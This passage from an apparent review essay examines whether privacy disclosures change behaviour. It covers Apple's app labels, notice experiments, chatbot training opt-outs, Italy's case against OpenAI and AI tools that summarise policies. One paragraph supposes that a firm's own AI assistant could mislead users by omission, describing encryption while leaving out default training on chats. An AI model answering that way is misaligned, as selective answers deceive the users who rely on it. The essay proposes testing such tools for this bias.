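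But the gap kept widening after the labels appeared. Bian and colleagues attribute this to growing awareness of the labels, although the prompt could also have widened it. Ending the data before April 2021 would have been the simplest way to check, but none of their reported robustness checks does this.

The share prices are even harder to interpret, because for a company whose app got its label in mid-December, the six-month period ran until mid-June and so included the prompt. Investors reacted to it almost immediately, and app companies' shares lost 2% to 3% relative to the market models within 30 days.

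The 14% fall also seems large because Apple puts the labels below the ratings and reviews, where people have to scroll to see them. If the labels caused the whole fall, about one in seven people who would otherwise have downloaded the average app must have seen or heard about its label and changed their mind. Few other disclosures get nearly that much attention. Jin also wondered why so few developers changed their labels if customers were reacting so strongly.

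People may decide against an app because they misunderstood its privacy label. Those who think "Data Used to Track You" covers any online tracking may be more alarmed by it than those who know Apple's narrower definition. A fall in downloads is therefore weak evidence that people understood the label.

The labels probably put some people off, because the fall began before the prompt and was largest for the apps with the most to disclose. But the labels alone likely account for less than the full 14%. An experiment could separate the effect of the labels from that of the prompt by showing people different disclosures while keeping everything else the same. In *The Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2025) registered a plan for a survey of this kind, using an imaginary app, but it would measure people's preferences rather than their downloads.

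### App rankings and Threads

Another study of the labels found a much smaller effect. Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, followed the top 100 apps in each of 22 App Store categories from November 2020 to June 2021 and used each app's rank to measure demand. After publishing a label, free apps fell by about 0.5% in their category's rankings, so an app in 50th place would have dropped by a quarter of a place. Free strategy games that disclosed tracking had the largest fall, at 3.7%, while some other kinds of app moved up. Paid apps showed no significant change overall.

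Garg and Telang had no Android comparison, and their method could have missed part of the effect. If every app in a category loses 14% of its downloads, the rankings don't change. Garg and Telang also counted only apps that were ranked both before and after the label, which leaves out any app that lost enough downloads to fall off the list.

Even so, Garg and Telang's result is hard to reconcile with a large immediate effect. Apps got their labels at different times, so an app that lost downloads because of its label should have fallen in rank against rivals that didn't have one yet. Suppose downloads are inversely proportional to rank, so that the app in 50th place gets twice as many as the app in 100th. An app in 50th place that lost 14% of its downloads while its rivals lost none would fall to about 58th. Garg and Telang found no drop close to that size, at least in the weeks around the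 label's release.

When Meta launched its social network Threads, users asked why its privacy label listed health and fitness data, which a social network has no obvious reason to collect. According to 9to5Mac's *Do an app's privacy labels influence your decision to download it?*, this criticism had virtually no effect on the app's growth, and Threads became the most downloaded social media app in the App Store. Nobody knows how many more people would have joined if the label had been shorter. But the case fits Bian and colleagues' finding that popular apps lose less from these labels, since people who want to follow particular accounts on Threads can't follow them in a more private app.

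People report stronger reactions in surveys. Garg and Telang cite a 2012 study by Boyles and colleagues in which 54% of app users had decided against installing an app after learning what data it collected, and 30% had uninstalled one. Those answers may well be true, but someone who once rejected a torch app may have accepted the next fifty without looking. The survey shows only that many people have reacted to a disclosure at some point, whereas the download figures measure how often they do.

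### The fake health survey

Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment on simplified notices, which found no gain in understanding, also tested whether the notices changed what people were willing to reveal. A market research firm asked people intimate questions about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, people saw one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. All six versions described the same policy, but they used anywhere from none to all of the recommended techniques, such as clear titles and concrete examples.

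Ben-Shahar and Chilton reported that clearer versions of a privacy policy had little or no effect on people's willingness to share personal information. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the clearest version told people that the researchers would sell their data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it secure. People were still happy with the policy, and those who had seen only a blank screen were satisfied too.

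The experiment was a harder test for disclosure than the App Store. Everyone faced the same policy, so the notice couldn't help anyone find a survey that would treat their answers better. People had also already started the survey, so they could protect themselves only by refusing to answer or by lying. Some may have trusted a professional research firm more than they trusted the text. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting a notice won't change behaviour in a setting like this, but it doesn't rule out an effect where people are choosing between firms.

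People's expectations may also matter more than a disclosure's wording. In another experiment that the Law School describes, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from Facebook's policy on facial recognition or Google's on the automated analysis of emails. Some read older, vague wording, and others read newer, explicit wording. The two groups reacted in the same way, although they seemed to have read the extracts closely. Many people believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the wording was vague. If people already assume that a company can scan their emails, a notice confirming it gives them little reason to change what they do.

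In an online experiment described in Public Citizen's *Joshua Mitts Experiment on Mandatory Disclosure*, people responded to warnings when they could choose another provider. One group of participants picked out unfavourable terms they wouldn't expect in two types of consumer contract. Other participants then chose between very similar providers, with pop-up warnings about one of them. Three warnings made no difference, but six reduced the number of people who chose that provider by 20% to 30%. If every website showed that many pop-ups, people would probably learn to close them without reading them.

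Many people also leave relevant information unread when it is one click away. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, asked people online whether they would share personal data. When they had to click to see what keeping the data private would cost them, 56% didn't click, and only 40% refused to share. Jargon can't explain why so many people ignored this information, because it was about their own money and data.

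Researchers disagree about why people who say they value privacy give it up so easily, a pattern known as the "privacy paradox". Huan Tang, who worked on the study of app downloads, told Knowledge at Wharton that consumers "don't even know what data is being shared and collected", and that they protect themselves once the information is easy to digest. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) tested the question in an online field experiment and concluded that people's choices reflect uncertainty about the risk, not indifference to it.

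The two explanations call for different disclosures. If people lack facts about what firms collect, a label that lists the data should help. If they can't judge the risk, the list won't be enough, because an entry such as "Precise Location" doesn't show how likely a stalker, an insurer or anyone else is to get the data.

### Opting out of AI training

AI chatbots often give users a way to act on a disclosure without giving up the product, but few people use it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six American developers it examined train their models on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out.

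For *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a month. Only 15 (7%) said they had opted out of having their chats used for training.

About 76% had heard that companies might train models on chats, but only 29%, or 61 people, knew that they could opt out. Only 15 people in the whole survey had done so, which means at least 46 of the 61 who knew about the setting had not used it. If everyone had known about the setting and behaved like those 61 people, at most a quarter would have opted out. Better disclosure could therefore have raised the opt-out rate a good deal, but most people's chats would still have been used for training.

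Many users may not mind their data being used for training. Malki and colleagues asked people about ten possible risks or practices, including data leaks and the sale of information to credit agencies, and respondents were least worried about training. About 74% were only slightly concerned about it or not concerned at all. Leaving the setting alone was a reasonable choice for them and isn't evidence that disclosure failed. Tao and colleagues cite the 7% as a sign of digital resignation, and some people in the survey did express cynicism or feel overwhelmed by the technology, but resignation doesn't explain why people who weren't worried left the setting alone.

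Some of those who weren't worried may have misunderstood what opting out does. When asked, 54% correctly said that the company would stop using their chats in future but that the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from their earlier chats. People who believe this can reasonably put off the decision, because they expect to be able to undo the training later.

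All these figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. About 24% said they had read the chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use, which seems high given how rarely people open such documents. The 7% may also be too high.

Most users will have whichever setting a firm makes the default. Anthropic used to train its models on chats with Claude only if users switched this on. Under a policy that took effect on 25 September 2025, it may use chats unless users switch this off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Someone who never touched the setting would have gone from being left out of training to being included.

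Apple's prompt left tracking off unless people allowed it, and 82% of those who saw it did not. Chatbot training had the opposite default, and in Malki and colleagues' survey 93% had not opted out. People may object more to tracking by advertisers than to chatbot training. But most people kept the default in both cases, so a high or low opt-out rate is weak evidence of how well a firm explained the choice.

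### Prices, feeds and removed posts

Disclosures about algorithms often appear while people can still act on them. Since 2025, New York has required firms to tell customers, beside the price, when they have used personal data to set it. Similar notices had no significant effect on purchases in the OECD's experiment, but people spending their own money in a real shop might be more attentive.

Researchers could also study New York's rule with the method that Bian and colleagues used. They could compare online retailers' sales to customers in New York and in a neighbouring state, before and after the notices appeared, using retailers that sell throughout the United States. A fall in New York alone would suggest that the notices put people off buying, unless the retailers had also changed their prices there.

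Neither Guo and Wei nor Haque and colleagues observed anyone using feed controls, and Castleman and Korolova asked people to choose "See less". These studies therefore can't show whether an explanation would lead anyone to use a control.

Even people who want explanations may not use them to change their feeds. Someone who taps "Why this video" may only be curious. A platform could measure the effect by showing the explanation to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half changed their settings over the next month. It would also have to check that the settings worked, because people who change a setting and see no difference will probably stop using it.

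Telling users why their post was removed has a better chance of changing behaviour. The explanation concerns something they have just done, they probably want to know it, and they can often act on it. If a notice reads "We removed your post because it included someone's home address", the user could post it again without the address. "Your post broke our community standards" doesn't tell them what to change. Yet most of the explanations of moderation decisions that Guo and Wei found offered no way to challenge the decision.

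It is hard to measure how giving people a specific reason for a moderation decision affects their behaviour. Moderators may take more trouble to explain themselves to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those people will break fewer rules anyway. Simply comparing how often people break the same rule again could therefore make specific reasons look more effective than they are. To avoid this, a platform would have to decide at random who gets a specific reason and who gets the standard message.

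### When disclosures work

The clearest effects came from Apple's labels and Mitts's six warnings, which both reached people while they were choosing. An app's label is on the same page as the install button, while a privacy policy usually appears after someone has decided to sign up, when stopping means giving up something they already want.

People could also compare their options. Apple's privacy labels use the same headings for every app, so someone can compare two weather apps and see that only one collects data for tracking. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants saw only one policy, so they had nothing to compare it with. Long privacy policies are also hard to compare because each firm organises its own differently.

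The messages were also short, but being short isn't enough. The OECD's price notices were short, large and next to the price, and they failed. Three of Mitts's pop-ups also failed, while six succeeded. A short message seems to help mainly because people can take it in while doing something else, but they still have to notice it and see why it matters.

Whether people have an alternative seems to matter at least as much as how a disclosure is worded. The most popular apps lost fewer downloads than others, and apps that collected little data gained some, as one would expect if people avoided intrusive apps only when they could find a replacement. Chatbot users who can opt out are an exception, since they have an easy alternative and mostly ignore it. But they have to know that the setting exists, find it and care enough to change it, and nothing reminds them of it during a conversation.

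These are only a few cases, and the features occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Apple's labels were at once timely, short and easy to compare. An experiment could vary one feature at a time, for example by showing the same label before or after installation, or with and without a more private app beside it.

New York's price notice could be a good disclosure to improve first. A shopper who learns that a firm used their personal data to set a price still doesn't know whether they are paying more or less than other people. Firms could show the standard price beside the personalised one, so that shoppers can compare them, and let shoppers buy at the standard price.

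## Can experts or AI tools read disclosures for the public?

Even if a firm showed the standard price beside the personalised one, each shopper would still have to notice the difference. Defenders of disclosure often reply that most people don't need to read disclosures as long as somebody competent does. This works only if there are enough careful readers, the disclosures contain the detail those readers need, and their findings reach the public or lead the firm to change.

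### The informed minority

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, trace the argument to Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde (1979), who reasoned that a minority of buyers can protect the rest. If enough buyers compare contract terms and sellers can't tell which ones do, sellers in a competitive market have to offer everyone good terms. American courts have relied on this idea. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a restriction in a software licence, reasoning that competition between vendors protects consumers.

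Suppose an app earns €10 a year from each user, including €1 from selling their data. If it stops selling data, it loses €1 from every user. If it keeps selling, it loses €10 from each user who reads the policy and leaves. Stopping therefore pays only if more than 10% of users would leave. If only 0.2% would leave, stopping pays only if data sales bring in less than two cents a year per user.

Schwartz and Wilde gave an example in which prices became competitive once a third of buyers compared them. They thought the same could happen with contract terms if a third of those buyers, or about 11% of all buyers, compared terms too. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two shoppers per thousand read the licence, the figure the OECD cites. Even two per thousand is about 55 times lower than 11%.

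The 2009 version also estimated what it would cost sellers to add one term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support. Sellers would make more money by losing every shopper who reads the licence than by offering this term, probably even if ten or a hundred times as many shoppers read licences. Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so the few who read them may do so mainly when they don't trust the seller. Large firms may still offer decent terms, but to protect their reputations rather than because some shoppers read the licences.

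Making the documents easier to find doesn't seem to attract many more readers. According to *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, the drafters of a set of American principles for software contracts expected disclosure to produce an informed minority. But Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy whether or not the licence was one-sided, so their reading put no pressure on the seller.

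Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the effort of reading and understanding the terms deters people, because opening them takes almost no effort. Plainer wording might therefore enlarge the minority who read the terms, but probably not fifty-fold. When American lenders had to state interest rates in a standard way, the share of families who could accurately estimate the rate on their own loans rose only from 14% to 21%, even though an interest rate matters more to most borrowers than any clause about data.

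Privacy labels may do better than licences. If Apple's labels caused even half of the fall in downloads that followed them, they deterred about 7% of potential users, a loss some developers could not ignore.

Opt-out settings also weaken the argument. Schwartz and Wilde assumed that the seller can't treat readers and non-readers differently, but an opt-out setting lets a firm do that. A chatbot user who reads the policy and opts out of training protects only their own chats. The firm keeps that customer and can still train on the chats of users who haven't opted out.

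### Italy's case against OpenAI

Even a few regulators can matter, because one decision can affect millions of users. In March 2023, after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It also examined the privacy policy then in force. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to inform people properly. The other grounds were the legal basis for training, the handling of the breach, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to carry out a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered.

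In *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision imposing the fine, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali objected that the policy was available only in English and that people signing up could not read it before entering their details. It also objected that the policy covered only the data of ChatGPT's users, although OpenAI had trained its models on online information about people who had never used the product.

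The Garante also objected to vague wording. OpenAI wrote that it might use personal information to "improve" its services and "conduct research", which did not tell users that their chats helped to train the model. It listed its purposes and its types of data separately without matching them, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI used their contact details only to contact them or also for research.

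Experts were well placed to find these faults. A lay reader might have noticed that the policy was in English, but people who had never used ChatGPT had no reason to open it and discover that it didn't mention them.

OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, research papers and other items since 2016. It cited its model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence that it had been open about training on public internet data. Those documents informed researchers, but an Italian whose blog was in the training data was unlikely to find them. OpenAI had a better answer about its users, because a pop-up had warned them from the start that its trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems.

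On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a firm has its main EU office normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over.

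The court considered only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it didn't rule on whether the privacy policy was good enough. Its decision also ended the Garante's most direct attempt to reach the public, an order requiring OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, assumes that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, the regulator may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case nobody could penalise that conduct. If so, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could escape their fines by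 opening an EU office before they decide.

### Other expert readers

Other regulators have fined firms over transparency, but the cases can take years to settle. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) that Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 for failing to inform people properly. Ireland set that amount after other countries' authorities objected to its draft decision and the EU's joint board required a much higher penalty. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision, and in February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice sent that challenge back to a lower court.

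Such cases are also rare. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total. The campaign group noyb calculated in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, while firms were still contesting billions in court. A firm with a defective disclosure can therefore expect a long wait before it has to pay a fine.

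Even disclosures written for experts may not give them useful information, as X showed when it released its feed code without the weights. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission a record of every decision to remove or restrict content, and the Commission publishes these records in a database. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) describe how little researchers can learn from it in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*.

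A platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision. The records omit the content to protect privacy, so the category is the main clue to which rule the platform enforced. But more than 99.8% of the records cite a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law, and platforms seldom fill in the optional fields that would give more detail.

The categories also overlap. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", for example, includes nudity and age restrictions, although the scheme also has a category for the protection of minors. Everything a platform prohibits breaches its terms, so a platform can always correctly choose this catch-all without explaining further.

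Experts also cannot find every problem with a disclosure by reading it. They can find a contradiction by comparing documents, as Xian and colleagues did with American banks, but not a false statement that is consistent with everything else the firm has written. Benzaamia and colleagues had to run searches from new accounts to show that YouTube's advert notices were selective, and Karnam and colleagues had to log what their accounts watched to discover that Instagram's data copies were incomplete. Experts can help the public most when they can check a disclosure against what the firm does.

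### New text or new practices?

Firms do rewrite their disclosures under pressure. Tao and colleagues compared 3,463 sentence-level edits to AI firms' privacy documents with a timeline of events. They concluded that product launches and regulators' actions were the main causes, though edits often followed regulators' actions only after a delay. Some edits made the text less precise by replacing the name of a law with a broader phrase. Firms also seem to have copied clauses from one another, which leaves a careful reader with less to compare.

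An edited policy doesn't show that the firm treats people's data differently. In June 2024, Italy's competition authority fined Meta €3.5 million, partly for not immediately telling people who joined Instagram on the web that it used their data commercially (Arab News, *Italy fines Meta $3.8 million over data use, account transparency*, 2024). Meta said it had already made changes for Italian users since August 2023 to be more transparent about this, according to PYMNTS, but it did not say that it would use less of their data.

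OpenAI's response to the Garante went further. In April 2023 it added a link at the top of its privacy policy to a notice on how it develops its models. It also introduced age checks in Italy and told the Garante about a tool that let anyone object to the use of their data for training. The age checks followed an explicit order, so they are evidence that enforcement can change practices, but only weak evidence that disclosure alone does. In February 2023, before the Garante stepped in, users could already opt out of training through an online form.

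Egan argued that having to disclose a practice can deter a firm from it, and investors' reaction to privacy labels would give firms a further reason to be careful. But Anthropic disclosed its switch to training on chats by default and still went ahead. Researchers could measure the effect properly by recording the data that apps send before and after a new disclosure rule. If an app's label changed but its traffic didn't, the rule would have changed only what the firm disclosed. Frik and colleagues made such recordings for telehealth apps, but only at one point in time.

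### AI tools that read policies

AI tools could help where human experts are too few, since a tool can read any policy within seconds. Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant*, describe one designed to run in a browser or on a phone. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the policy on the website, strips out menus and other clutter, and splits the text into paragraphs or list items.
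2. A language model labels each passage from a fixed list covering, for example, the type of data, who receives it, how long the firm keeps it and what users can control. If the model can't classify a passage confidently, it marks it as ambiguous.
3. The tool combines the labels into a risk score from 0 to 100. Finding another harmful practice can never lower the score.
4. It writes a short explanation of each risk, tied to the passage it came from so that the user can check it.
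5. When a website with a high score asks for sensitive information, it shows a warning.

The researchers compared the tool's labels with those of human annotators, using the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The tool's average score was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for a language model that simply summarised the policy and 0.58 for a program using fixed rules. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.76 would mean that about one label in four was wrong and that the tool missed about one in four of the correct ones. Splitting the policy into passages helped most, and without it the score fell to 0.66.

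Kalvakuntla and colleagues also report that people who used the tool understood policies significantly better and made choices closer to their stated preferences. They give neither the number of participants nor the scores, so readers cannot judge how large the benefit was.

A tool that scores only what a firm admits could also reward vagueness. Suppose one firm writes "We sell your location to advertisers" in its app's policy and another writes "We may share some information with partners". The second app might be marked "ambiguous" and get a lower risk score than the first, even if it sells the same data. A better tool would treat a vague answer to an important question as a warning.

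Ranucci and colleagues found much lower agreement between a model and a human reader on a harder task, sorting the terms of 31 large online services into the EU database's categories. They used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and checked 75 passages against the judgement of one researcher without legal training.

The model found all 37 passages that the researcher considered relevant, but also flagged 23 others. It did worse at choosing the specific categories, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.43. Its accuracy of 94% means little, because a model that assigned no categories would have scored about 96%.

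Ranucci and colleagues can't tell how much the model, the single annotator and the overlapping categories each contributed to the disagreement. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can reliably choose the right category when two are equally correct.

A tool has to find a firm's rules before it can read them. Bellack (2026) reports in *Practical transparency #2* that Harvard's Transparency Hub, a public archive of platform rules, contains 134 types of document from 671 companies, and that 99 of those types appear only once. Bellack proposes that every website keep a simple text file in a standard place, listing the name and address of each of its rules documents. Several similar proposals since 2013 have failed, and Bellack suspects this is because each covered too narrow a set of documents.

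### Who answers for a wrong summary?

Small errors add up in a summary. If a summary contains ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The user bears most of the risk. Someone who accepts a policy because a third-party tool wrongly indicated that the firm doesn't sell data has still accepted the policy, and the firm can fairly say it never made that promise. Kalvakuntla and colleagues warn that their assistant is no substitute for legal review, as the makers of most such tools presumably would.

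A firm should find it harder to deny responsibility for what its own AI tool tells users. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its chatbot had given a passenger about fares. The same reasoning would make sense for a tool that explains a firm's privacy policy, since the firm chose to offer the tool and users have good reason to believe it. The GDPR also requires firms to inform people clearly, so an AI tool can supplement a privacy policy but doesn't excuse the firm from writing it clearly.

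Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic offer AI tools that answer questions about the firms' own documents. These could help users, who can ask "Do you train on my chats?" in their own words without knowing which document contains the answer. But a firm's own tool isn't neutral, and it could mislead without giving false information. Asked "Is my data safe?", it could correctly describe encryption and staff access controls but leave out that the firm uses chats for training unless the user objects.

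To test whether a firm's AI tool favours the firm, researchers could give it and a rival's model the same documents and questions, then have lawyers check the answers for errors and omissions. Users can protect themselves to some extent by asking specific questions and checking the passage that each answer relies on. An independent tool is less likely to favour the firm, but it can't supply facts missing from the firm's documents.

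### Separate versions for separate readers

One document can't serve both experts and lay readers well, because experts want every data flow, exception and test result, while lay readers want a few facts that matter to them. Norval and colleagues propose designing disclosures as interfaces around the needs of the people who receive them, while keeping the raw data available for deeper analysis and checking. In their user study, participants found such an interface more usable and felt more confident that they understood the information, though, as with telehealth labels, greater confidence doesn't prove that they understood it better.

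OpenAI's defence in Italy shows how publishing separate versions can fail. OpenAI had technical papers for researchers and a privacy policy for users, but nothing for people who used neither. A firm therefore has to decide who its disclosures affect before deciding how many versions to write.

Separate versions can also contradict each other, as American banks' standard forms and longer policies do. A short version is easier to trust if each statement links to the passage it summarises, so that a journalist or a regulator's software can compare the two. Regulators could also hold firms to whichever version gives people more protection. A firm whose summary said "We don't share your location" could not then rely on an exception in the full policy, and would have good reason to check that the two agreed before publishing.
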